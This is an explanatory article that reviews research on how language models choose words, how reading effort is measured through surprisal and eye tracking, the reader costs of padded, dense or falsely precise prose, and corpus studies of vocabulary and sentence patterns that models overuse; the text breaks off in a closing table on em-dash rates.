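# How well language models choose their phrases, and what their prose costs readers

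## How a language model picks words, and how reading effort is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, each depending on all the text before it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people now read their prose in emails, reports, code comments and search results. The prose is grammatical and usually fluent, but readers first complained that it sounds generic and, more recently, that it is hard to follow. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) starts from a widespread impression that AI text has recently become more difficult.

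Both complaints concern phrase choice, which means choosing one wording over others that would express the same content. For example, a writer can report that a committee rejected a proposal, turned it down or voted against it. Models may choose differently from human writers without increasing reading effort, so the two questions are separate. Reading effort here means the time and effort a reader needs to work out what a text means, including rereading and checking.

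### Choosing the next token

Models work on tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. The phrase "the unbelievable consequences" may be five or six tokens, according to Liu and Mei's *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading* (2026). The model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Ordinary sampling builds a phrase one token at a time in this way, without comparing finished phrasings.

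Suppose the text so far is "After two hours the committee" and only four words can follow. A setting called temperature changes the four words' probabilities before the model draws one at random. It raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
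| rejected | 68% | 50% | 38% |
| declined | 25% | 30% | 29% |
| shelved | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| binned | 1% | 5% | 12% |

At temperature 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Near 0 it picks "rejected" almost every time, and at 2 it picks "binned" about one time in eight. Temperature never changes the ranking of the words, so making "binned" the most likely word requires changing the model.

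Temperature is one decoding strategy, a rule for choosing a token from the model's probabilities. Other strategies discard unlikely tokens before sampling.

### Where the probabilities come from

Developers first train a base model, whose only task is to predict text. The training procedure feeds it passages from a very large collection and adjusts its internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. The trained model continues text in the style of that collection, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

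All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it often begins with instruction tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. The model learns to respond to requests and also picks up the phrasing of the people or models that wrote the examples.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences. Its score serves as a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score usually covers the whole answer, so a phrase can become more common because it tends to appear in answers people liked, even if nobody liked the phrase itself.

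Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the predicted preference with a check that a program can run, such as whether the final number is correct or the code passes its tests. Clark and colleagues point out that this training rewards correctness but not necessarily clarity. Some developers release a model at several stages of training, so researchers can compare its wording before and after post-training. The open Olmo 3 family, for example, has a base version, an "Instruct" version and a "Think" version trained for reasoning.

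### Measuring the effort of reading

The cheapest laboratory method is self-paced reading. A participant presses a button to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In the usual version, each press also hides the previous word, so participants can't look back. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, object that the method is unnatural and that each recorded time combines several stages of comprehension.

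Eye tracking leaves the whole text on the screen and records where the reader looks. Eyes do not glide along a line. They rest on a spot (a fixation), then jump (a saccade), usually forward and sometimes back to earlier text, which is a regression. Researchers turn this record into several timings for each word:

- First fixation duration is the length of the first rest on the word.
- Gaze duration adds up all the fixations on the word before the eyes first leave it.
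- Total fixation time includes later visits as well.
- Go-past time runs from the first fixation on a word until the eyes move beyond it, so it counts any rereading of earlier words in between.

A sentence that makes readers go back to its beginning can seem almost effortless to read when measured by gaze duration, but very difficult when measured by go-past time.

An unpredictable word can also slow readers on the words after it, a delay psychologists call spillover. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, analysed eye movements from 10 people reading British newspaper text and button presses from 35 students reading short American passages. With eye tracking, an unpredictable word slowed readers immediately and on the following word. With button presses, the slowdown started only at the next word and lasted until the third word after.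 The total slowdown was nearly identical, which is some evidence that the two methods measure the same thing.

Neither method shows that anyone understood the text. People can read a page quickly and take in nothing, so experimenters add comprehension questions. Smith and Levy excluded three participants whose answers were no better than chance. In *EMTeC*, Bolliger, Haller and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 107 native English speakers reading texts generated by three language models under five decoding strategies. Each text came with a comprehension question and ratings for difficulty and engagement.

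### Surprisal

Probability is also the best-studied predictor of how long a reader spends on a word. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of a word's probability adds 1 bit. A word with *p* = 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with *p* = 1/64 has 6 bits. In the table above, at temperature 1, "rejected" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "binned" about 4.3.

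Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, proposed surprisal as a measure of how difficult each word is to process. The main example was an old puzzle sentence, "the horse raced past the barn fell". It is grammatical (the horse that someone raced past the barn fell), but most people take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at the last word. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. In Hale's small hand-built grammar, no earlier word has a surprisal above 1 bit, but "fell" has 5.9 bits because it eliminates the reading that held nearly all the probability. Levy (2008), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, derived the same measure by treating difficulty as the work of shifting mental resources among possible interpretations as each word arrives.

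Smith and Levy then found that reading time rose linearly with surprisal, from near-certain words down to one-in-a-million words. So a fall in probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 slows a reader about as much as a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, although the second is a tiny change in absolute terms. Shain, Meister and colleagues found the same relationship in six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points (*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, 2024).

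In 2021, Brothers and Kuperberg reported a conflicting result from a controlled self-paced reading study, in which reading time followed raw probability rather than its logarithm. If that were right, differences in probability among unlikely words would hardly affect reading time. But Shain and colleagues got the logarithmic curve when they reanalysed those data with a language model's probabilities. Buggy and colleagues repeated the study with eye tracking in 2026, and FORRT's *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as a failure to replicate.

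A surprising word slows the reader only slightly. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) found that each bit of surprisal adds 2 to 4 milliseconds to the reading time of the word itself, in every language examined, and up to 2 more to that of the next word. A 6-bit word therefore takes about 10 to 20 milliseconds longer to read than a 1-bit word, not counting the delay on the next word. If every word in a thousand-word text carried one extra bit, the text would take a few seconds longer to read, out of several minutes.

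Unusual wording may barely slow readers who keep moving forward, but rereading can add much more time. Timkey and colleagues had 368 people read difficult sentences, including three kinds of garden path, and compared the results with predictions from 409 sets of surprisal estimates. When readers kept moving forward, the ambiguity slowed them by about 17 milliseconds at the critical word, and surprisal from GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) predicted 12. When readers went back, go-past time at the following word was 584 milliseconds longer than in the unambiguous version, while the largest prediction from any model was 29. Surprisal accounts for routine reading but misses most of the extra time readers need when they have misparsed a sentence and must repair it.

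The probabilities that matter for reading effort are the reader's, which nobody can observe, so researchers substitute a language model's. Better models are worse substitutes. Shain and colleagues and Liu and Mei both found that the smallest GPT-2 fits human reading times better than much larger models do. One explanation is that large models have memorised names and rare word combinations that still slow people down; another is that the models' probabilities are overconfident. In either case, a phrase can surprise a reader even when the model that wrote it gave it a high probability.

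### Distance between words

Some sentences are hard to read even when every word is fairly ordinary, because grammatically linked words are far apart. Dependency length is the number of words between two linked words, such as a verb and its subject. In "The report that the auditors sent to the board last week was wrong", a reader has to remember "report" for nine words before reaching its verb, "was".

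Edward Gibson's account of this rests on memory. Each new word has to connect to something earlier, and earlier material becomes harder to retrieve as more words pile up after it. Grodner and Gibson (2005), in *Consequences of the Serial Nature of Linguistic Input for Sentenial Complexity*, tested the idea on pairs like these:

- The reporter who sent the photographer to the editor hoped for a story.
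- The reporter who the photographer sent to the editor hoped for a story.

Both sentences use the same words. Grodner and Gibson measured the distance between linked words by counting the new people, things and events that the link spans. In the first sentence, "sent" attaches to its subject, for a score of 1. In the second, it must attach to "photographer" and also link back to "who" as its object, for a total score of 3. The memory account therefore predicts difficulty at "sent". An account based on expectation predicts it earlier, at "the photographer", where the sentence departs from the usual English order.

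Grodner and Gibson concluded from their reading times that experience alone could not easily explain the pattern and that memory is a real constraint. In newer eye-tracking data, however, Timkey and colleagues found that regressions in sentences of the second type more than doubled at the noun ("photographer") and fell slightly at the verb. The location of the increase favours expectation, but surprisal predicted only a fraction of its size. Both memory and expectation seem to contribute, though how much each contributes is unsettled. There is wider support for the broader claim that connecting distant words takes effort. Gibson (2025), in *Syntax*, uses that effort to explain many reading-time and brain-imaging results, and languages in general tend to keep linked words close.

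### Spreading information evenly

Uniform information density is the hypothesis that speakers and writers spread information evenly through a sentence to avoid overloading listeners and readers. *A Cross-Linguistic Pressure for Uniform Information Density in Word Order* (2023) gives optional words as one way they might do this. English allows both "She knew the answer was wrong" and "She knew that the answer was wrong". The extra "that" adds almost no meaning, but it signals that a clause is coming, so the words after it are less surprising.

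Whether spreading information evenly saves effort depends on how effort grows with surprisal. Suppose a writer has to convey 12 bits of information in four words. The writer could put 3 bits on each word, or 1 bit on each of the first three and 9 on the last. If effort is proportional to surprisal, both sentences take 12 units of effort. If effort grows faster than surprisal, say as its square, the even sentence takes 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 36 units and the uneven one takes 1 + 1 + 1 + 81 = 84. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* (2021) explains that the hypothesis depends on effort growing faster than surprisal, so that very surprising words are disproportionately hard.

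The reading data mostly suggest that reading time rises in a straight line with surprisal. Smith and Levy looked for a steeper rise at high surprisal and found none, and Shain and colleagues found that a straight line predicted reading times better than curves that steepen. They also caution that a slight steepening would be hard to detect. So uniform information density has decent support as a description of how people write and talk, but weaker support as an explanation of why that would help a reader. It could help by reducing rereading, if readers tend to get lost in dense passages, but word-by-word timings of forward reading would not show this.

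### What makes a phrase good

"Good phrase choice" can mean fluency, fit to the intended meaning, or ease for the reader, and a sentence can have one without the others. Of these, fluency is closest to what a base model learns, because fluent wording resembles what people have written before. "The committee shelved the proposal" is fluent, but it is wrong if the committee rejected the proposal for good, because a shelved proposal can be taken up again later. "The horse raced past the barn fell" fits its meaning exactly, but most readers stumble over it.

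Generic wording, which would suit many subjects equally well, is harder to detect. "The committee reached an important decision" is fluent, true and quick to read, so an eye tracker would show no sign of difficulty, but the sentence doesn't tell readers what happened to the proposal.

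## The argument that machine prose leaves extra work to the reader

Generic wording at least costs readers little time. Some critics of machine prose make a stronger complaint, that its phrases put readers to work for no reward. The complaint rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Readers assume that a writer chose each phrase for a reason.
2. When a phrase is odd, or longer than it needs to be, readers look for the reason.
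3. Language models sometimes produce phrases that have no such reason behind them.
4. In those cases readers search for nothing, or settle on a meaning that nobody intended.

### Why readers look for a reason

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of this search. People in conversation expect one another to give enough information but not too much, to have evidence for it, to stay relevant and to be clear. Grice called these expectations the maxims of quantity, quality, relation and manner. When a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners usually assume the speaker is still cooperating and look for a further meaning that would make the remark fit. If a host asks whether the soup was good and the guest answers that it was hot, the host concludes that it wasn't good.

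*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) notes that Grice did not claim that people always reason this way. The scheme also doesn't explain how listeners arrive at one hidden meaning rather than another. *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* (Dale and Reiter, 1995) raised the possibility that the maxims only approximate a simpler habit, in which people may ask why a speaker used an unexpected wording instead of the expected one. There was too little data at the time to tell whether this was right.

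According to relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed from Grice's work, anyone who addresses an audience implies that the message is worth the effort of processing it. A phrase that takes more effort therefore leads readers to expect more meaning. The theory also holds that listeners accept the first interpretation that satisfies their expectations, as *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) explains. The reader of an empty phrase may therefore not struggle at all, and may misread it without noticing.

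Eye movements show that listeners infer reasons for a speaker's small words. When people hear "pick up the tall cup", they look at the tall cup sooner if a short one is also in view, because they assume "tall" is there to distinguish the two. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review a 2011 experiment in which Grodner and Sedivy compared an ordinary speaker with one whom they described as having an impairment that affects language. The second speaker also misnamed objects and kept adding needless words. Listeners showed the usual effect with the ordinary speaker but not with the second. Gardner and colleagues later found that a session of odd wording was enough to remove the effect, even without any description of the speaker.

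People can stop looking for reasons behind a speaker's choice of phrase once they learn that the speaker often has none. If they treat language models the same way, they should waste less effort as they gain experience, but they would also miss the phrases that did matter.

The evidence on machines is mixed. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, describe an earlier study in which people read less into an ambiguous message when they thought it came from ChatGPT rather than an adult, even though they rated ChatGPT's abilities highly. In their own experiment, 114 people monitored four simulated drones with a spoken assistant. One version left out whatever a briefing had already covered, for example announcing "battery low" without naming the drone. Participants understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as full ones and did not report more mental effort. People will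 evidently fill gaps that a machine leaves, at least under time pressure. But this assistant chose what to omit by modelling what each listener knew, so every gap corresponded to a specific detail that the listener could recover.

Das and colleagues use a standard formula for this kind of inference:

L(*meaning* | *phrase*) ∝ S(*phrase* | *meaning*) × P(*meaning*)

When someone reads a phrase, their confidence in a meaning (L) is proportional to how likely the writer would be to pick that phrase for that meaning (S), multiplied by how plausible the meaning was beforehand (P).

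In an invented example, a reader learns from a report that a committee "shelved" a proposal and wants to know whether it can come back. Before seeing the word, the reader thinks both answers are equally likely. A careful writer would choose "shelved" 60% of the time if the proposal can come back and 10% of the time if it can't, so the reader should now be 86% sure that it can (0.6 out of 0.7). A careless writer uses "shelved" 30% of the time in either case, so the reader should stay at 50%, but will be 86% sure if they mistake this writer for the careful one.

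Language models fall somewhere between those two writers. A model should give "shelved" a higher probability if the earlier text includes minutes recording that the proposal was put off until next year. So the claim that models never have a reason for a phrase is too strong, and researchers need to measure how closely the wording follows the meaning.

### The little hat

Writer and professional editor Eve Fairbanks illustrates the argument in The Atlantic's *The Biggest Tell That Something Was Written By AI* (2026). Fairbanks asked ChatGPT Pro whether it could viciously dismantle an argument about the stock market. The reply listed things it could be dismissive of, including "market delusions wearing a little tech-futurist hat". Fairbanks asked why the hat was little and not big.

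The model began sensibly by explaining that "little" is funnier. It then compared the delusion to a raccoon that had found a conference badge. Fairbanks asked why it was a raccoon and not a dog or a frog. The model replied that raccoons live in "morally humid environments" and have "logistical agency", while frogs have "existential agency". When Fairbanks suggested that the raccoon made no sense as a metaphor, the model agreed and then added a raccoon in a trench coat.

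Fairbanks concludes that these sentences are grammatically perfect but meaningless, and that all substantially AI-generated writing is like this underneath. When human writers get stuck, they often realize that the idea itself is wrong, but a model produces the next sentence regardless. As an editor, Fairbanks finds the results almost impossible to repair because the tone, word choices, structure and facts are all slightly off.

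One strange conversation can't support a claim about all machine writing. The model's explanations are also not a record of how it came to produce "little". *The LLM Style*, a reply on the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money, describes the exchange as a request to predict some text, followed by a request to predict text about that text. Human writers can invent reasons afterwards too. And convention gives "little" a meaning in the original phrase even if nobody chose the word. English speakers often use it to belittle, the model learned from their writing, and readers get the joke without help.

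"Logistical agency" has no such convention to establish its meaning. A reader can only ask what the writer meant by it, and here that question has no good answer. The argument is strongest for phrases like this one.

Readers may keep trying to understand such a phrase because they assume the writer understood it. The computer company Oxide observes in its staff guidelines on using language models that readers can assume this because writing normally takes more work than reading. The assumption fails if the sender generated the text and barely read it, and readers may then be looking for an idea that isn't there.

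### Readers who notice nothing, and readers who object anyway

The Lawyers, Guns and Money reply expresses doubt that AI writing looks uncanny to people who don't spend much time working with text. *People who never use AI are very bad at spotting AI-generated text* (2026), a blog post, relays the result of a small American experiment that gives this some support. Four people who rarely or never used ChatGPT did about as well as chance at telling human articles from machine ones, while five who used chatbots almost daily at work collectively misjudged one text in 300. But the two groups differed in their use of chatbots, not in whether they edited for a living. Someone can also fail to recognise machine text and still have to read a paragraph twice.

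Other critics object to the lack of accountability behind machine prose rather than to its wording. *We Dislike LLM Output, Not Because of Comprehension* (2026) argues that people are black boxes to one another too, and that we accept this because people have something to lose and must answer for what they claim. On this view, understanding something partly means taking on that responsibility. We can't hold a language model responsible as we would a colleague, and we can't inspect and correct it well enough to treat it as an ordinary tool. The essay covers model output in general, including code, but its conclusion applies to prose too, since even a perfectly clear report would be objectionable if nobody took responsibility for it.

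Johanna Larsson, in *The social contract of writing*, objects to the missing effort even when the content is correct and the prose is fine. In 404 Media's *Your AI Use Is Breaking My Brain*, Jason Koebler describes another burden, constantly wondering whether a person wrote something. While listening to a podcast about taxes, Koebler noticed one AI-sounding phrase after another in the introduction, stopped following the content and began to wonder how much of the show a model had written. Familiar phrases triggered this real mental effort, although Koebler could understand the phrases perfectly well.

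These objections concern who wrote the text, so better wording would not answer them. An experiment on reading effort therefore has to hide the source from readers, or it will also measure their suspicion and resentment.

### Padding, density and false precision

Complaints about effort mix up three different costs.

Padding uses many words to convey little content. *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* reduces Grice's maxims to "Don't include elements that don't do anything", and padding breaks that rule. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, gives a 35-word sentence from a model-written policy report. The sentence lists six areas, from hiring to educational assessment, before its main point, that algorithmic systems raise "profound, multi-dimensional, and deeply interconnected questions about equity". Six words would be enough: algorithmic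 systems raise questions about equity. Bakhshi puts the reader's gain from the longer version at nearly zero. That is slightly harsh, since the list does name the areas, but most readers of such a report would already know them. Padding can also mislead because, as Bakhshi points out, readers may take emphatic wording as a sign of strong evidence.

Dense prose has the opposite problem, because it packs too much meaning into each word. Clark and colleagues open their paper with a deliberately dense sentence that describes itself as "quietly eating its own reader-patience budget — footnote it". A reader has to work out that the "reader-patience budget" is the amount of patience a reader has, that "eating" is a metaphor, and that "footnote" is a verb. A plainer version might be "This sentence is trying your patience, so put it in a footnote."

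Short wording can work when readers are able to fill in what it leaves out. The drone alerts worked because the briefing had already supplied the missing information, and the assistant named the drone when it expected that listeners couldn't fill in the name themselves. The same sentence may be easy for a colleague who shares the background and very hard for someone who doesn't.

False precision is wording that sounds exact but has no definite meaning, such as "logistical agency" or "morally humid". *10 Ways AI Is Ruining Your Students' Writing* criticises an AI sentence in which a folktale deliberately subverts itself and bravely exposes something. A folktale can't do anything deliberately or bravely, and the sentence hides the fact that the interpreter noticed the tale undermining its own message.

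Suppose a workplace report describes a committee's rejection of a proposal as "structurally provisional". The phrase sounds like a technical category, but the reader still can't tell whether the proposal may come back. Rereading the phrase wouldn't help, nor would more wording like it, so the reader has to ask the sender, check the minutes or guess.

### Cost per idea

A rough calculation can compare the time a reader spends per idea in different texts. The texts here are invented, and the reader reads 240 words a minute, or 4 a second. The time per idea in seconds is the number of words multiplied by the number of readings, divided by 4 and then by the number of ideas.

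| Text | Words | Readings | Ideas | Seconds per idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded report | 300 | 1 | 3 decisions | 25 |
| Short report | 60 | 1 | 3 decisions | 5 |
| Dense sentence | 12 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Plain sentence | 25 | 1 | 1 | about 6 |

The padded report doesn't feel difficult to read, but the reader takes five times as long to find each decision. The dense sentence takes about 50% longer to read than the plain one, even though it has half as many words.

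If the reader needs only two passes, the dense sentence takes 6 seconds, about as long as the plain one. Someone could read the short report in full five times before it took as long as the padded one. Cutting words therefore usually saves time, unless the shorter version forces a lot of rereading or readers can't work out the meaning at all. The calculation uses the same time for every pass, although people often reread only part of a sentence.

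False precision doesn't fit in the table, because the reader can't get the idea by rereading. If a reader spends two minutes writing to the sender about "structurally provisional", those two words have taken more time than the whole padded report, which took 75 seconds.

### Why predictable wording should be easy

Surprisal theory, which links reading time to how unexpected each word is, seems to contradict this argument. Models are built to produce likely words, and people read likely words quickly, so machine prose should be easier to read than human prose, at least word by word.

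Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, put numbers on the puzzle. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles without adding or dropping facts. Average surprisal fell by 6.5%, yet the predicted reading time per word rose by 1.6%, from 229.9 to 233.4 milliseconds. The rewrites used longer and rarer words, and these tend to slow readers even where the context makes them predictable. The rewrites were also slightly shorter, so the predicted time for a whole article fell from 117.1 seconds to 115.6. (Both totals imply about 260 words a minute, close to the speed in the table.)

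The study's reading times came from a program trained on eye-tracking records, not from people reading the articles. On test passages, the program's estimates were off by about 15 milliseconds a word, roughly four times the difference between the human and machine versions. Averaging over hundreds of articles removes random errors but not a consistent bias, which is possible because the program learned from people reading human prose. The task also left little room for padding, since the language model had to keep to the facts of an existing article. The articles that the model shortened most tended to show the largest increases in time per word, which fits the density complaint.

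Even a perfect measurement of time per word would miss much of what the critics describe. Padding can be highly predictable and still take 25 seconds per decision. Dense prose may be unpredictable, since Clark and colleagues expect that a system under pressure to be brief will skip common, predictable words, which would raise the average surprisal of the rest. An odd, falsely precise phrase like "logistical agency" would barely slow a reader who kept going, and the larger burden would come from checking it or acting on a wrong guess about its meaning.

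### What each version predicts

The three complaints predict different results, so experiments can separate them.

| Complaint | While reading | Afterwards | Effect of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Normal or fast per word, little rereading, long total time | Few facts learned per minute | Cutting words saves time and loses nothing |
| Density | Slower words and more rereading, especially without background knowledge | More wrong answers about the content | Adding the missing words helps |
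| False precision | Possibly no sign of trouble | Readers feel sure but disagree about the meaning | Only someone who knows the intended meaning can fix it |

The general argument about wasted searching also predicts that readers will work harder on a text's odd phrases if they believe a careful person wrote it than if they believe a model generated it. The accountability view instead predicts that people will think less of a text once they learn that nobody takes responsibility for it, even if they read it just as quickly and understood it just as well.

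Padding and density also need opposite edits, so an instruction to be brief should help with a padded report but could make a dense one worse.

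## Which words and sentence patterns models overuse compared with human writers

A tell is a word or pattern that a model uses far more often than human writers do. Word counts from machine text mean little without comparable human text, because topic also affects word choice. For example, a model writing about hospitals will use "patient" more often than a novelist does. Researchers therefore pair each machine text with human writing on the same topic, or with a human author's continuation of the same passage, and count the differences.

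### Participles and abstract nouns

Reinhart and colleagues published a detailed grammatical comparison of this kind in the journal PNAS in February 2025. They collected 12,000 English texts by people, drawn from academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs, and film and television scripts. They took roughly the first 1,000 words of each text, split that passage in half, and had six models each continue the first half for about 500 words. Each opening has seven continuations, one by its human author and six by models.

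They did the same with 12,000 texts from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a standard collection for linguists. Its publisher deletes ten words in every 200 for copyright reasons. The gaps might have disrupted the grammatical analysis, so the team also built its own collection. After removing cases where models refused or gave very short answers, the team had 8,290 complete sets from its own collection and 9,615 from the standard one.

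A program then counted 66 features in every text, using a list that the linguist Douglas Biber developed to describe how kinds of writing differ. Two of them turned out to be especially common in machine text:

- A present participial clause hangs on a verb ending in "-ing". GPT-4o wrote "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows", which has two.
- A nominalisation is a noun made from a verb or adjective, such as "destruction" from "destroy". One sentence by a Llama 3 model contains four: "deforestation", "destruction", "pollution" and "consumption".

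The instruction-tuned models used participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate and nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times. Style guides also warn against the passive without a named agent ("the model was fitted"), but GPT-4o used it about half as often as people did.

Meta released both base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, which made it possible to compare them. The base versions used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions were much further from those rates. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the research, *is it human or is it ai*, also reports that the differences were largest for instruction-tuned models. Size made little difference, as the Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) was no closer to human grammar than the one with 8 billion.

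The base models only continued the text, while the tuned models also got an instruction to match its style, tone and diction. If anything, this difference makes the result more striking, because the tuned models departed further from the human style despite that instruction.

Vocabulary showed the same split. GPT-4o and its smaller sibling used "camaraderie", "palpable", "tapestry" and "intricate" at more than 100 times the human rate, and certain obscenities at less than a hundredth of the human rate. Ratios like these need checking, though. The smaller Llama base model used the name "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because it got stuck in a single document and repeated the name 308 times.

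Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Llama 3, so these rates don't describe what people read today, but the grammatical pattern has persisted. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) repeated the comparison across several kinds of text with open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Every model used more participial clauses and nominalisations than people in every kind of text, except the Qwen models when writing short stories. Every model also used longer words.

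*Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews older comparisons in which people used words that mark how sure a writer is, such as "might" and "should", more often than models did. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses phrases such as "may provide" at over 100 times the human rate, according to the Ukrainian news report *Дослідники назвали нові слова й фрази, які можуть видавати текст, написаний ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026).

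### Excess words in scientific abstracts

Matched texts show what a model writes when a researcher prompts it. To find out how much of a model's vocabulary reaches published papers, Kobak and colleagues (2025) studied biomedical abstracts. They compared how often words appeared with how often earlier years would lead them to expect, a method borrowed from epidemiologists, who estimate excess deaths in a bad year the same way.

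*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports, from an analysis of more than 15 million PubMed abstracts, that a language model had processed at least 13.5% of those from 2024. The estimate is based on words that suddenly became more common. If "delve" appeared in 1 abstract in 1,000 for years and then suddenly in 11, something new must have affected at least 10 abstracts in every 1,000. The true number is probably higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding "delve". Combining many such words raises the minimum.

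The same review cites estimates of the share of text that models had modified. In about 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024, the share reached 22% in computer science and 9% in mathematics and in the Nature journals. In peer reviews at AI conferences, it was 6.5% to 16.9%.

The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) objects that comparisons over time can't easily distinguish the habits of AI from other changes in the language. Use of "pandemic", for example, rose sharply in 2020 for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The objection is weaker for words like "delve", because no new disease or discovery would explain their rise. But the method can't separate how strongly models overuse a word from how many scientists use models. A fall in the count for "delve" could mean that scientists had stopped using models, that they had learned to delete the word, or that developers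 had trained models to use it less.

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) identified overused words without relying on dates, by comparing human and machine continuations of the same passages. Its English list includes "align", "crucial" and "potential", which earlier studies had also identified, as well as "revolutionize" and "revitalize", which hardly occurred in the human continuations. Words for care, emphasis and importance appeared on the lists for several languages, so the overuse isn't limited to English.

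### Graphite's count of tells

The largest recent count is *AI Tells* (2026) by Gregory Druck, chief AI officer of Graphite, a firm that sells search optimisation. Druck compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 10,000 articles on the same topics from each of nine models. An October update added a tenth model, Claude Opus 5.5.

A tell is a word, a phrase of two or three words, or a "frame" that occurs at least twice as often in a model's articles as in the human ones, after adjusting for the amount of text, and that meets a minimum frequency. A frame is a pattern with gaps of up to three words, such as "why _ matters", which covers "why sleep matters" and "why your credit score matters".

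Some of the largest ratios belong to frames and short phrases:

| Model | Pattern | Times the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | "this matters" | 116 |
| Claude Opus 5 | "less like a _ and more like" | 105 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | "is more than a _ it" | 98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | "looking ahead the" | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | "dependable" | 23 |
| Gemini | intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" | 13 |
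| GPT-6 Astra | corrective framing such as "rather than" and "not just" | 12 |

Corrective framing means describing something by what it is not. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines a related but more dramatic pattern, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation". Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, reports early signs that models overuse this pattern in some genres and underuse it in others.

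A model can use a phrase far more often than people do and still use it rarely. Suppose people write "less like a _ and more like" once in a million words. A model that used it 105 times as often would include it in about one 1,000-word article in ten. If people use corrective phrases 200 times in a million words, a model that used them 12 times as often would average two or three per article of that length, so someone reading a single article would be far more likely to notice them, despite the smaller ratio.

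Druck reports "more than 7,000" tells for the newest model from each of three companies (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and "nearly 13,000" for what seems to be all nine models. The larger total must count a tell shared by several models only once, because the counts for just four of the models add up to about 13,200. Astra has around 3,700, and the three Claude versions in the study have 3,746, 3,059 and 2,666.

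Both totals can count the same habit more than once. If "looking ahead the" is a tell, "looking ahead" may well be another, and both come from the habit of ending articles with a comment about the future. The totals also depend on the cut-off. A phrase that one version uses at 2.1 times the human rate and the next at 1.9 times will drop off the list, although no reader could notice the change.

The firm has published its word lists and the articles, so others can check the counts. Franzen (2026) explains in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that every model received the same prompt, with no instruction to imitate a human author or avoid known signs of AI writing. The counts therefore describe only the models' default behaviour. A model given a sample of the desired style might write differently, although the tuned models in Reinhart and colleagues' study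 had 500 words of the right style to copy and still drifted away from it.

It is also unclear how closely the models' articles match the human ones in content. According to InternetUA, the models had to summarise the human articles and rewrite them, but two articles on one topic can still contain different material. Opus 5.5 uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. It might phrase the same advice differently, or it might give more advice, and only the first would strictly be phrase choice.

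### Fewer dashes, different tells

The em dash is the most famous sign of AI writing, but several of the newest models no longer overuse it. Pew Research Center counts it among the marks of AI writing on the web, together with Oxford commas, certain vocabulary and phrases of the "not X but Y" type. Druck found that Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than the human writers did, that Gemini 3.1 Pro also uses far fewer, and that Claude Opus 5 uses them at about the human rate. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released later in September, uses almost none.

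The Economist had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write versions of its articles from summaries, then compared 1.2 million words of human and machine prose. Gruber (2026) quotes a passage reporting that only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, and that ChatGPT used markedly fewer than the human writers or the other models. The models used fewer commas and semicolons than the human writers, hardly any parentheses, and more Latinate word endings.

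How often a model uses dashes depends heavily on what it is writing. IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays dash counts by Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, for chat replies from August and September. 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9.

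| Kind of text | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Opus 5: 2.92 per 1,000 words | Opus 5.5: 0.015 per 1,000 words |
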